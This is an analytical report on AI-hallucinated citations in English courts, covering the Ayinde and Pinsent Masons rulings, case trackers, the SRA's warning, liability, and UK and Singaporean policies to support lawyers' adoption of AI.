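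Sharp also rejected a tax tribunal's suggestion that people could reduce the danger by telling an AI tool not to answer when it was unsure. She thought this made no material difference, and that the critical safeguard was to check the tool's answers.

The judgment sets out what a court can do when a lawyer files false material:

| Response | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Rarely enough on its own |
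| Wasted costs order | The lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct cost another party money |
| Striking out a case | The false material makes the case an abuse of the court's process |
| Referral to a regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer files false citations |
| Contempt of court, up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |
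| Referral to the police | The lawyer deliberately set out to pervert the course of justice, a crime with a maximum sentence of life |

Striking out was a real possibility by then. A month earlier, another High Court judge had thrown out an appeal by a former solicitor who had cited 25 non-existent cases.

In Ayinde, the court thought the barrister had either deliberately cited false cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt. The court referred her to the Bar Standards Board but decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were open questions about her supervision. It referred her instructing solicitor to the SRA for his poor response to the council's letters. Al-Haroun's solicitor was not in contempt because he had not known the cases were false, but the court referred him to the SRA too.

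Regulators had been publishing warnings since 2023, but Sharp concluded that guidance alone was not working. Her most far-reaching point was that managing partners and heads of chambers now had to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers followed the guidance, and that future courts would ask whether those leaders had done so.

### Pinsent Masons and other cases since

A case in May 2026 tested that demand at a large firm with an AI policy and a professional tool. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Mullen (2026) heard a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else. The applicants' solicitors, Pinsent Masons, also asked him to release the practitioner from liability. On 20 March the judge asked what power he had to do that for a liquidator.

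A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program produced a rule that gave the court this power, with a real rule number but invented wording. Several of its answers included a warning to check the wording on the government's website, which would take a few minutes, but Lawyer A apparently never did. A partner and a senior associate each approved the letter without checking the rule, and it went to the court nine minutes after the last warning.

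Mullen looked up the rule and asked the firm to explain. Lawyer A went back to the program, whose output at one point included advice to admit frankly that the wording did not exist. In its second letter, the firm instead called the false text a "summary conclusion" drawn from several real rules. The judge could not accept this and ordered the lawyers to explain under oath. The firm then handed over 59 pages of Lawyer A's exchanges with the program.

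The judge publicly criticised the firm, the partner and the senior associate. He accepted that the two lawyers had not meant to mislead him, but said they should have checked. He was more troubled by Lawyer A, though he thought contempt proceedings would be disproportionate. The firm had already reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs.

The case shows that written warnings can achieve little. The firm's policy described hallucinations and required checks, yet the senior associate said she had not known at the time that AI could hallucinate. The firm's bad explanation may also have made the consequences worse. Mullen wrote that if the firm had told him the truth and apologised straight away, he might have taken no further action beyond making sure that the clients did not pay.

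Other decisions have applied the same principles to more kinds of people and documents:

- In a family case, a court found that an unregistered barrister who presented herself as a lawyer had misled it with AI hallucinations, though not deliberately. The judge was concerned that she played down how serious this was.
- A county court called a hearing on its own initiative over three documents from a solicitors' firm, with wrong citations and suspected AI use, in an appeal about the return of goods (*Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026)). The underlying dispute was a small claim, so courts evidently do not save this scrutiny for large ones.
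- In a trade mark appeal, the tribunal held that people without lawyers also have a duty not to cite fabricated authorities. They get more latitude for honest mistakes about what a real case means, according to Keystone Law's *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI*.
- A senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, where two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, which the blogger guestposter (2026) quotes in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

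The prosecutor's case matters even for firms that try to avoid the risk by not buying AI. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so a lawyer can rely on AI without having decided to use it.

A police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot is more disturbing than any of these. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing another Guardian report, the officer gave it a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal upheld the offender's four-year sentence but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. An embellished statement changes the evidence and is harder to detect than an invented case, because a judge can look up the law but only the witness knows what she really said.

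### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the main public list of such cases. It had 1,598 entries from around the world on 9 June 2026, including 59 from the UK and 1,115 from the United States, Goodman reported. By 10 October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, an American legal data company. The list grew by nearly five entries a day between those dates, though some of the additions may be older decisions he had only just found.

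In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and describes their inclusion as a judgment call. He does not try to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

An entry therefore does not necessarily mean that a lawyer was punished. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most entries involve people representing themselves. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill counted 587 that involved a lawyer, and only 116 of those recorded a professional sanction. Most did not identify the AI tool. Where they did, ChatGPT was most common, but products sold specifically to lawyers also appeared.

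Counts for the UK vary with the method. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list that includes suspected cases, and it grew from 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 on 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, Bot Mutiny reports. Lee added 24 in eight weeks, so the Bureau probably applied a stricter test or missed some. Neither method would catch errors in the many small hearings that never lead to a published judgment.

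### Why the count is not an error rate

Nobody knows how many court documents people in the UK have prepared with AI. If the number is 20,000, Lee's 100 cases amount to 0.5 per cent of them. If it is two million, they amount to 0.005 per cent. The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

**recorded cases = AI-assisted documents × share with a false citation × share that somebody notices × share that reach a published decision**

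Suppose that in one year people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents, 1 per cent contain a false citation, and a fifth of those documents lead to a published decision. That makes 20 recorded cases. The next year people file 40,000 documents and only 0.5 per cent contain a false citation, but judges are more alert and two fifths of those documents lead to a published decision. That makes 80 recorded cases, four times as many as the year before, even though the error rate has halved.

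The totals could therefore be rising whether AI is becoming more or less reliable, and whether lawyers are becoming more or less careful. Tests of newer models suggest that AI is becoming more reliable. The totals do show that false citations still reach judges regularly, more than three years after the first notorious case in New York.

The courts could measure the rate themselves by drawing 2,000 documents at random from 2026 and another 2,000 from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and checking every citation in both. The 2021 sample is needed because lawyers made citation errors before AI, so only the increase could be due to it. Software could do most of the first pass, which only has to establish whether each cited case exists.

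### Errors that are harder to find

Checking only that each cited case exists would miss many of the errors in these judgments. Of Al-Haroun's 45 authorities, 27 were real, but many of those did not support his argument. In Ayinde, somebody had to read the relevant section of the Housing Act to notice that "may" had been misstated as "requires".

The second Pinsent Masons letter is the best example. The senior associate did check it, and the rules it cited were real and accurately described, but the reasoning was faulty because those rules had nothing to do with how the false text had come about. She told the court she had been confused about why one of the rules was there, but she approved the letter because she assumed that Lawyer A had done proper research.

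Omissions are even harder to find, because only someone who knows the client's best point will notice that an argument leaves it out. Hicks places arguments that subtly hurt the client at the far end of the range of AI mistakes. Such arguments rarely appear in the records, because an opponent who notices a weak argument has a strong incentive to say nothing and win the case.

Contracts don't get even that check until the parties have a dispute. The published cases are therefore a sample of the errors that are easiest to find, in the part of legal work where someone is most likely to look for them. For a City firm that mainly handles deals, a clean record in court is very little evidence of the quality of its AI-assisted drafting.

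### The SRA's warning

On 17 August 2026 the SRA issued a formal warning notice about the problem. According to the Law Gazette, it had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. The reports are not findings of misconduct, and the Gazette said some investigations were continuing.

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) creates no new rules. It explains how the existing ones apply to solicitors and firms that use AI:

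- Solicitors must make sure that each case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a citation others can verify, and supports their argument.
- Supervisors remain accountable for the work of the people they manage and must supervise it effectively.
- Firms must have systems to manage the risks of AI, and supervisors with appropriate experience.
- Everyone must keep client information confidential, whichever tool they use.

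A solicitor who has only confirmed that a case exists has not met the second half of the first requirement, which is the more demanding half.

A solicitor or firm that fails to have "proper regard" to the notice risks disciplinary action. The SRA can fine or rebuke solicitors itself and take the most serious cases to an independent tribunal, which can end a solicitor's career. The notice also says that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence for filing false citations.

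The specialists' complaint in Cox's article that the warning came late is partly fair. The SRA had described hallucinations in a report in November 2023, so solicitors had no excuse for ignorance. But Sharp told the profession in June 2025 that guidance was not enough, and the SRA took another 14 months to issue a notice that consists mostly of guidance. By then, Pinsent Masons and the American firm Sullivan & Cromwell had each had well-publicised AI errors. An earlier notice might not have prevented the Pinsent Masons case, since Lawyer A had already failed to heed many warnings, but it might have given managing partners a stronger reason to check that people in their firms were reading them.

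### Who pays for a mistake

Responsibility for an AI error falls on several parties, for different reasons.

| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| The lawyer | Professional discipline, and the court's penalties for false material |
| The firm | Supervision and systems, and usually the client's claim for negligence |
| The insurer | Civil claims that the firm's policy covers, but generally not a regulator's fines |
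| The software supplier | Whatever it promised in its contract with the firm |

The AI supplier often bears the smallest share of the loss. Suppose an AI tool drafts a faulty clause, the law firm misses it, and the client loses £2m. The client sues the firm, which it hired. The firm pays the £50,000 excess on its policy and its insurer pays the remaining £1.95m. If the supplier's contract limits its liability to a year's fees of £100,000, the firm and its insurer can recover at most that amount, and only if they prove that the supplier broke the contract. If the supplier promised only a drafting aid for a lawyer to review, a faulty clause may not break the contract.

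Gatehouse Law's *The ghost in the machine* predicts that cases like Pinsent Masons will lead to a new kind of negligence claim. The cases published so far would make weak negligence claims because a client must show a loss. Haringey had housed Ayinde before the costs hearing, and the Pinsent Masons clients got most of what they wanted and had their extra costs paid by the firm. Larger claims are more likely to come from contracts and may take years to arrive. A claim usually falls under the professional insurance policy in force when the claim is made, so an insurer in 2032 could be paying for errors in a contract drafted in 2026. Insurers have little experience to help them price that risk, so they may instead ask firms for evidence of their checks, which would give those checks a commercial value.

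This division makes sense for false citations, which the lawyer can prevent more easily than anyone else, but not for some other errors. If a research tool lacks a year of appeal judgments, the supplier can fix the gap once, while a thousand firms would each have to discover it. A supplier that bears little of the loss has less reason to fix it, unless buyers insist on better terms. Large firms can negotiate those terms, but a sole practitioner usually has to accept the standard contract.

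### Confidentiality and privilege

Solicitors must keep clients' affairs confidential. Legal privilege is the client's related right to refuse to show the other side or the court what passed between client and lawyer. It normally applies only if the communication has stayed confidential.

In a 2026 immigration decision, the Upper Tribunal said that putting client letters into an open tool like ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". The SRA draws on this in its notice, warning that such use will probably breach confidentiality and that the client may lose privilege permanently. The tribunal was mainly concerned with false citations, and its description of the technology is too sweeping. Text typed into a chatbot goes to the company that runs it and does not appear on a public web page. A stronger objection is that the company may keep the text, let its staff read it or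 train a model on it, and the firm has no contract to stop this.

The SRA says that both free and paid tools can be unsafe, so a tool's terms and settings matter more than its price. It expects firms to make sure that client data stays in a secure environment, outsiders cannot see it, nobody trains a model on it without authorisation, and the supplier does not keep it longer than necessary. Firms already share client papers with translators and data centres on similar conditions. In-house lawyers need to take particular care, because their employer may have built its AI tools for other departments.

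Clients can create the same problem without their lawyer's knowledge. In England, legal advice privilege covers communications with lawyers, and a chatbot is not a lawyer. Someone who describes a dispute to a chatbot before hiring a solicitor may therefore create a document the other side can ask to see, although a separate privilege protects some preparation for a lawsuit. Solicitors would do well to mention this to clients at the first meeting.

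AI tools also keep much fuller records than people do. The Pinsent Masons transcripts showed, minute by minute, which warnings Lawyer A had received. Such records may be uncomfortable for a firm, but they could also clear a lawyer who did check.

### Possible court rules on AI

After Ayinde, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on procedure in the civil courts, set up a working group on AI in court documents. Ahmed and Akhter reported in *Managing AI at the coalface* that the group would consider changes to the procedural rules. When Mullen decided the Pinsent Masons case in May 2026, he still relied on Ayinde and lawyers' existing duties.

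A rule could require lawyers to declare whether they had used AI. This could have helped in the Pinsent Masons case, since neither supervisor knew that Lawyer A had used it. But as AI becomes part of word processors and search engines, nearly every lawyer would have to declare it, so judges would learn little. A federal appeals court in the United States considered a similar rule and decided against it, according to Vaquill. A declaration that a named lawyer had read every authority cited would be more useful, because it would apply however the lawyer had found them.

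The case for a special rule is stronger for witness statements. A judge can check the sources cited in a legal argument but can't look up what a witness remembers. If AI has made a hesitant account sound fluent and certain, the judge may believe it more than the witness's own words deserve. Banning every use would go too far, since AI can help a witness with poor English, but the court should at least know who or what chose the words.

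### Whether liability deters firms or reassures them

Sackman wants businesses to have the confidence to use AI, but these cases could reduce it. Mason writes in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that the Pinsent Masons judgment alarmed many law firm leaders. Firms may also be too cautious because they bear the cost of errors while much of the saving may go to their clients.

The law is less harsh than strict liability, which means liability without fault. A wasted costs order requires improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct, and contempt requires more than negligence. The standard comes close to strict only for invented citations, because any proper check would reveal them. Courts penalise lawyers who use AI without making that check. If a document cites 20 authorities and a lawyer takes three minutes to confirm each one and its key passage, the check takes an hour. If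 AI has saved four hours of drafting, the lawyer still saves three.

Large firms have continued to adopt AI. Addleshaw Goddard's firm-wide agreement with Harvey came six months after the Pinsent Masons judgment and three months after the SRA's warning. One contract cannot show what other firms would have done under gentler rules, but it is evidence against a general retreat from AI. Small organisations may react differently. Haringey Law Centre was an overstretched charity that relied on outside barristers and did not check their citations. An office like that would struggle to spare an extra hour for every document, and avoiding AI may seem safer.

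The opposite reading, that clear responsibility creates confidence, is convincing when applied to clients. A company that hires a solicitor knows whom to sue and that the firm is insured, and it does not need to understand how the AI works. Customers of an unregulated chatbot have much weaker protection. No survey seems to have asked clients whether this affects their choice, so the argument is based on their incentives rather than their observed behaviour.

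In litigation, firms now know what to check and who must do it. They also know from Mullen that a prompt and honest admission may spare them the most serious consequences. The duty to check is equally binding outside court, but what it requires is unclear. A firm that uses AI to review 2,000 contracts cannot tell from Ayinde or the SRA's notice whether it must reread them all or may check a sample of 100. Rereading them all would save almost nothing, but if the firm samples, it may have to defend that decision years later. The SRA would remove more of this uncertainty by publishing a worked example of the sample size it would accept for a particular kind of review than by issuing another warning about invented cases.

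## What the British and Singaporean governments have done to encourage adoption

The AI Growth Lab for legal services is the British government's main attempt to make lawyers more confident about using AI. In August and September 2026, it gave firms a chance to take questions to their regulator, such as how many AI-reviewed contracts they must reread. Singapore's government goes further by providing grants towards software, consultants for small firms and a state-backed research tool that answers legal questions.

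### How the AI Growth Lab began

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from October 2025 to January 2026, proposed a sandbox for the whole economy, with "targeted regulatory modifications" for AI products that current rules hold back. This proposal was more ambitious than the lab that opened.

Ministers would need an Act of Parliament for that, but not for the advisory version they launched on 8 June 2026, with legal services as the first sector. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* gives two reasons for choosing the sector: strong demand from the industry, and evidence that clearer information about existing rules could speed up development.

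The lab is an advisory sandbox, so it explains the rules to firms but does not exempt them from any. Admission is not an approval or endorsement of a firm's product. The SRA, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the LSB and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, take part. The Bar Standards Board is not listed as a participant, so barristers would have to ask it separately about their conduct rules.

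Applications to the government's Advisory AI Growth Lab for legal services opened on 3 August and closed on 27 September. According to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* (2026), law firms, conveyancers, lawtech companies, AI developers, public bodies and unregulated providers could apply. Their products did not have to be ready for sale, but each applicant needed a regulatory problem that the lab could help with, such as client confidentiality, legal privilege or the use of client data. Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* reported that the ministry would choose around a dozen ideas.

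Participants pay nothing and get what the Law Gazette calls a "single front door" to the regulators for up to nine months. By early December the ministry did not appear to have announced who had won a place. Even a firm that started the day after applications closed could stay until late June 2027, so it's too early to tell whether the lab works.

The lab has only a dozen places, so it will have little direct effect on how many lawyers use AI. It could have a much larger indirect effect if the regulators publish the answers they give. For example, a published answer about sampling contracts would help every firm that reviews contracts, not just the firm that asked, which might otherwise gain an advantage over its rivals.

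### One product's route through the lab

One official example is a tool that reads the documents for a house sale and flags possible problems. In June, before anyone could apply to the sandbox, the Legal Services Board described a conveyancing firm as already testing such a tool there, so the example is probably hypothetical. A similar, invented product shows what the lab can and can't do.

A small firm of licensed conveyancers has built software that reads the lease, the title documents and the seller's answers to standard questions. In one pack, it notices that the ground rent doubles every ten years, which could make the flat hard to sell. The firm wants to use the tool itself, sell it to solicitors and eventually offer it to home buyers. In the lab, it might go through these stages:

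1. The firm describes the tool and the questions it can't answer alone, and the relevant regulators review its application.
2. The Information Commissioner's Office explains whether the firm may test the software on 5,000 old packs, which contain sellers' personal information.
3. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers explains what a conveyancer must check before relying on a report that finds no problems. The SRA answers the same question for solicitors.
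4. The firm compares the tool's reports with those of experienced conveyancers, and changes the tool so that each warning links to the clause behind it.
5. The firm leaves with test results and a better understanding of its duties, but without a certificate.

The third stage is probably the most valuable. If the two regulators gave different answers, the firm might have to build two versions of its product, and it is much cheaper to find that out before launch. The LSB says a large law firm with a tool for conveyancing and family work has already taken its questions about data to three regulators together.

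Better advice would not remove all the risk. If the tool misses three serious defects in every 100, a buyer who suffers a loss can sue the conveyancer who relied on it. The lab can help the conveyancer understand what a careful professional would have checked, but none of its four partner bodies is an insurer, and an insurer will decide what the firm pays for cover.

The lab may also find that a rule is an unnecessary obstacle. If the Council for Licensed Conveyancers wrote the rule, the Council can change it afterwards with the LSB's approval. If the rule is in an Act of Parliament, none of the four bodies can remove it. The firm could already sell its reports to home buyers, because anyone may give ordinary legal advice, but it would still need an authorised person to prepare the document that transfers the property.

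### The version that could change the rules

Under the original proposal, businesses would have tested temporary changes to the rules, and ministers could have made some changes permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less closely than an Act. The law firm Wiggin noted that the legislation would also set "red lines" to protect certain rules from any change. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether safety would be one of them. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the lab would have safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

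The government then announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws. According to the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in July, the Bill would let ministers temporarily change or switch off legislation for approved businesses, and make the change permanent if tests showed it was safe and effective. The Bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by early December. Until it becomes law, the advisory lab is the only version open to legal businesses.

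Some respondents to the call for evidence will not mind the delay. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, wanted the government to help people understand existing rules instead of suspending safeguards. It listed consumer safety and data protection laws among those the government should never suspend. It also warned of "risk washing", in which a company uses its place in a sandbox to make a risky product look safe. The advisory lab is fairly close to what the programme asked for, though a company could still advertise its place there as a mark of quality.

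The Royal Statistical Society predicted in its *RSS submission to AI Growth Lab call for evidence* (2026) that a lab with power to change rules would make AI "somewhat easier" to adopt but would not address the biggest barriers, starting with a lack of skills. This fits the surveys of British business as a whole, but it is less clear that it applies to lawyers.

Power to change the law would also matter less in legal services than in, say, medicine, because so much legal work is already open to unregulated companies. It would matter most in the reserved activities, where ministers could, for example, let an insured but unauthorised company conduct small claims for 1,000 customers over a year. Garfield AI had to become a regulated law firm to do that work. Its authorisation shows that the present law doesn't shut out AI, but not how many other companies gave up because of the cost.

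### What earlier sandboxes achieved

Ministers cite the sandbox that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, opened in 2016. In a 2020 study for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues compared financial technology firms that entered the sandbox with firms that did not. Those that entered raised about 15 per cent more capital afterwards. Their chance of raising any capital rose by about 50 per cent, so a firm with a 20 per cent chance would have had a 30 per cent chance after entering.

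This is encouraging for start-ups, but it's weaker evidence for the AI Growth Lab. The FCA chose which firms to admit and may have picked those that investors would have liked anyway, which a comparison with other firms can only partly correct. The FCA could also go beyond advice in its sandbox, by granting a restricted licence for the test or waiving some of its own rules. And a lawtech company might find investors because of the lab but still fail to persuade high-street solicitors to use its product.

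Utah's sandbox is closer in subject. In 2020 the state's supreme court began to let companies owned by non-lawyers sell legal help under supervision, along with services that relied on software or people without a law licence. Unlike the British lab, the sandbox relaxed the rules. Participants had to send data regularly to the regulator, which looked for three kinds of harm: a wrong legal result, a customer's failure to use their legal rights, and the purchase of an unnecessary service.

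The regulator received few complaints relative to the number of services sold. This is somewhat reassuring, but people complain only about harm they notice. A tenant who follows bad advice and moves out may never learn that she could have stayed. Lawyers who reviewed a random sample of cases would find more of these mistakes.

The AI Growth Lab could produce better evidence than either scheme at little cost. If 60 businesses applied for 12 places, the ministry could follow the 12 it chose and the 12 that narrowly missed out, then compare how many had launched a product, how many lawyers used it and how often it was wrong. The groups would be too small for precise results, but ministers would still learn more from them than from a collection of success stories.

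### The Digital Assets Act

Sackman gave the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 as an example of an up-to-date legal framework. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can physically possess, such as a car, and rights a person can enforce by suing, such as a debt. A crypto-token fits neither description well. Under the Act, a digital asset can still be property even if it fits neither, and the courts decide which ones qualify.

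The difference matters most when something goes wrong, such as an exchange failing while it holds a customer's tokens. A customer who still owns the tokens may be able to take them back, while one who has only a claim for money must share whatever is left with the other creditors. English judges had already treated crypto-tokens as property in several cases, so the Act mainly confirmed and clarified existing law.

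The Act began as a bill from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, but the work started earlier. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group linked to LawtechUK, published a statement on the legal status of crypto-assets in November 2019 and later statements on digital securities and insolvency. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Sir Geoffrey Vos said the purpose was to remove private-law obstacles to using new technology. He hoped English law would also offer a predictable foundation for AI.

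A similar clarification for AI would be more useful to law firms than the Act is. It might set out, for example, who bears the loss when a supplier's software and a lawyer's inadequate checking both contribute to a mistake. The digital assets work took six years from the first statement to an Act. In City AM's *The world runs on English law*, a former Lord Chancellor approved of the direction but wanted a faster pace. If experts began preparing a statute on AI liability in 2026 and it took as long, it would arrive in 2032.

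### LawtechUK after October 2026

The Ministry of Justice set up LawtechUK in 2019 to support legal technology companies and encourage lawyers to use their products. CodeBase, an Edinburgh organisation that supports start-ups, has run it with the events company Legal Geek since 2023. LawtechUK had funding until 31 October 2026. Rose reported in December that the ministry had confirmed another £3.6m to extend it to March 2029, keeping CodeBase but dropping Legal Geek.

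In *Harnessing English law for economic growth*, a UK government speech from March 2026, David Lammy promised £1.5m a year for three years, or £4.5m in total. The new £3.6m covers only the 29 months from November 2026, at just under £1.5m a year. If the three years began in April, the months before November account for the £0.9m difference and the ministry has kept its promise.

LawtechUK's funding is small for the job. Investors are expected to put more than £400m into British lawtech in 2026, over 250 times as much, so the programme can't have much influence through money alone. It may do better by introducing companies to customers and running free events outside London. The ministry wants the next phase to focus on technology that widens access to legal services, while CodeBase's chief executive, Jon Hope, talks of moving AI "from curiosity to everyday practice". Hope's aim is closer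 to the minister's argument in City AM. LawtechUK could measure progress towards it by counting the small firms still using a new tool after a year.

### The December summit and strategy

The business and law summit that Sackman announced in September took place on 1 December 2026 at Mansion House in the City of London. The government launched the Ministry of Justice's five-year *English Law Promotion Strategy* (2026) there. The ministry counts 27 commitments in the strategy, though Rose (2026), in *Government English law strategy highlights legal regulation review*, counted 26.

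Most of the commitments that Rose describes concern the promotion of English law abroad. The government will tell legal businesses about export finance, work through the British Council and universities, and support a meeting of senior judges from the G20 countries in 2027. Four others have more to do with AI:

- The ministry will set out next year how it plans to review the regulation of legal services, with the aim of making it responsive to new technology while protecting consumers.
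- It will consider with regulators and professional bodies whether legal education gives people the skills that the sector needs.
- It will work with the Law Commission on reform of the law on AI, digital assets and sustainable finance.
- The government will talk to technology developers and users "before contractual choices become settled".

The last of these comes closest to addressing Sackman's fear that AI tools will default to other countries' law. Talking to developers early is sensible, because a default is easier to change before millions of people use it. But the government has no obvious way to make an American company change its product. Test results that showed a bias would strengthen the government's case.

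The review of regulation could matter more in the long run, since it might change which work the law reserves to authorised people. It will be slow, because the ministry plans only to explain its approach in 2027 and any new legislation would have to follow the review. Firms waiting for clearer rules may now have more reason to wait, because the rules could change.

A taskforce will lead the strategy, with annual progress reviews. The reviews will need a better baseline than the 40 per cent figure to show whether more contracts use English law.

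### Unregulated providers and consumer protection

The British government's enthusiasm for AI extends to companies that no legal regulator supervises. In its response to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, it praised four businesses, three of which are unregulated: amicable, which helps couples divorce; Valla, which helps people with problems at work; and Contend, whose AI assistant explains legal rights and helps prepare documents. Amicable is also setting up a regulated law firm. The fourth business, Law Fairy, has SRA authorisation. It combines AI with fixed legal rules and began with immigration law.

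Rose's report contains no objection to the choice of companies, but the choice is in some tension with the committee's own report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warned that gaps between regulators would leave some people harmed by AI unable to get redress. It also criticised the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. The committee had asked for uses of AI that "can demonstrably improve human rights". Rose describes what the four companies do, but gives no figures on how their customers fared.

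The case for these companies is that many of their customers would otherwise have no help. Someone with a £3,000 claim against an employer may not find a solicitor who will take it for a sensible fee. If an unregulated service gives good advice nine times out of ten, most of its customers are better off than they would be alone. Tighter rules could raise its costs until it served only people who could already afford a lawyer.

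The case against is mainly about the tenth customer. If a solicitor's mistake causes her to miss a deadline and lose the £3,000, she can complain to the Legal Ombudsman for free, and the firm must carry insurance. If an unregulated company makes the same mistake, she generally has to sue it herself, even though she needed help with her original claim. The company may have no insurance and no money. She may also have assumed that a legal regulator supervises any business that gives legal advice.

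Both arguments can be right, because they concern different customers. Parliament could stop short of full regulation and require paid legal AI services to carry insurance and join an ombudsman scheme, without making their staff qualify as lawyers. Insurance that cost £5 a customer would add little to the price of a £100 service, though it might force a free one to close. The LSB says its research found that people are open to AI in legal services but their trust depends on strong safeguards, transparency and accountability. That suggests some regulation could increase adoption.

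### Where Singapore's three quarters came from

Sackman's claim that three quarters of Singaporean lawyers have access to generative AI has no clear source. The closest figure from the conference she attended is in Pillai's speech, where he cited Thomson Reuters' 2026 *Future of Professionals* report for the claim that 74 per cent of professionals use AI several times a week. If that is her source, she misreported it, because the figure covers professionals in general, not Singaporean lawyers, and measures use, not access.

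She may instead have measured "access" by the share of lawyers who subscribe to LawNet, Singapore's main legal research service, because a subscription includes an AI search tool. That would also fit her description of lawyers using AI to research cases. This is only a guess, and there seems to be no public subscriber count to confirm it.

At the 2025 conference, the Asia-Pacific Legal Innovation and Technology Association presented a survey it had run with LexisNexis. Goodman reported that 88 per cent of respondents in Asia, excluding Hong Kong and mainland China, used AI at work. Half of all 287 respondents were Singaporean. LexisNexis research from August 2025 put the figure for UK legal professionals at more than 61 per cent.

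A gap of 27 percentage points would support Sackman's warning better than her own figure does. But both surveys involve a company that sells AI to lawyers, and people who answer a survey about legal technology are probably keener on it than their colleagues. The figures also don't show how often the lawyers used AI. At a meeting of British and Singaporean firms before the conference, large international firms generally reported higher use in Asia than elsewhere, which is consistent with the gap but anecdotal.

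### LawNet

The Singapore Academy of Law, a public body that promotes the country's law, has run the legal database LawNet for more than 35 years. In 2025 it added a retrieval tool that answers questions in ordinary language using the judgments and legislation in the database. The academy developed the tool with the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and first tuned it for contract law.

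Subscribers soon asked the tool about other areas of law. Kewk (2026) said in *Speech by The Honourable Justice Kewk Mean Luck at TechLaw.Fest 2026* that the academy had since tested it in those areas, found that it worked equally well and opened it for all Singapore law. The academy published its evaluation method and also found weaknesses, including in how the system finds the right material. Its safety assessment used a framework from the IMDA, which helped build the tool, so an outside test would still be useful.

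LawNet is gradually combining sources that lawyers used to search separately. Its AI search now includes the academy's textbooks, and readers of ten important statutes can see which cases have applied each section. For the Companies Act, AI also extracts the legal principles that judges have drawn from each provision. These features help lawyers establish whether a real case supports the argument, which is the harder part of checking.

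The academy also supplies Singapore legal material for other companies' software. In 2025 it made agreements with LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Legora that gave their users around the world access to Singapore's case law. Legora was also to work with the academy's standard contracts. In September 2026 Kewk announced a partnership that will put the academy's clauses, contracts and guides into LegalOn, an AI product for company lawyers.

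This is a more practical response to the problem of defaults than anything in Sackman's speech. A lawyer in Jakarta who asks LegalOn for a shareholders' agreement could receive one based on Singaporean clauses, with the academy named as the source. The British government can't simply copy the idea, because private publishers and law firms own most of the best English standard contracts. But it could ask professional bodies to produce a free set of common contracts under English law, in a form any AI developer may use.

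### Singapore's help for small firms

Singaporean law firms have been able to apply for government grants for technology since 2019, and in 2024 the government extended the grants to generative AI such as Microsoft's Copilot. Even with a grant, a small firm that has never bought an AI tool may choose a poor one or leave it unused.

The Legal Innovation and Future-Readiness Transformation programme, or LIFT, deals with this second difficulty. It helps small and medium-sized firms identify suitable tools and change how they work, with the consultancy PwC as adviser. A five-lawyer firm, for example, might find that it spends most of its time on tenancy disputes, then choose one drafting tool and decide who checks the results. Economists would count that work as part of the hidden investment behind a productivity gain.

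By September 2026, 23 firms had joined the pilot. It will close by the end of March 2027 so that the ministry can assess it. Pillai was still urging firms to sign up, so demand may have been lower than he hoped. The assessment should compare the 23 firms with similar ones that did not join, because firms that volunteer are likely to be better organised or more interested in technology than average.

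Pillai also announced LegalTech OnDemand, an online marketplace for buyers, users and suppliers of legal technology. It had not opened when he spoke, and he asked lawyers to join a mailing list. A marketplace can make products easier to find and lower prices, but it doesn't show which products work. The benchmark of how well AI models understand Singapore law could provide that information if LegalTech OnDemand displayed the scores next to the products.

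The government is following Pillai's warning against rushing into AI by testing LIFT on a few firms before deciding what to change. The academy is signing an agreement with two other bodies to train lawyers and paralegals and redesign their jobs. The government's ministers seem at least as concerned with helping slower firms choose well as with moving quickly.

### What each state supplies

| What a small firm might need | England and Wales | Singapore |
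|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the rules | Regulators' guidance; AI Growth Lab, about a dozen places | Government guide to generative AI in law |
| Legal sources for AI to search | Free official databases of legislation and judgments | LawNet, with its own AI tool, for subscribers |
| Money towards software | No dedicated grant among the measures above | Grants since 2019, for generative AI since 2024 |
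| Help to change how it works | LawtechUK events | LIFT, 23 firms |
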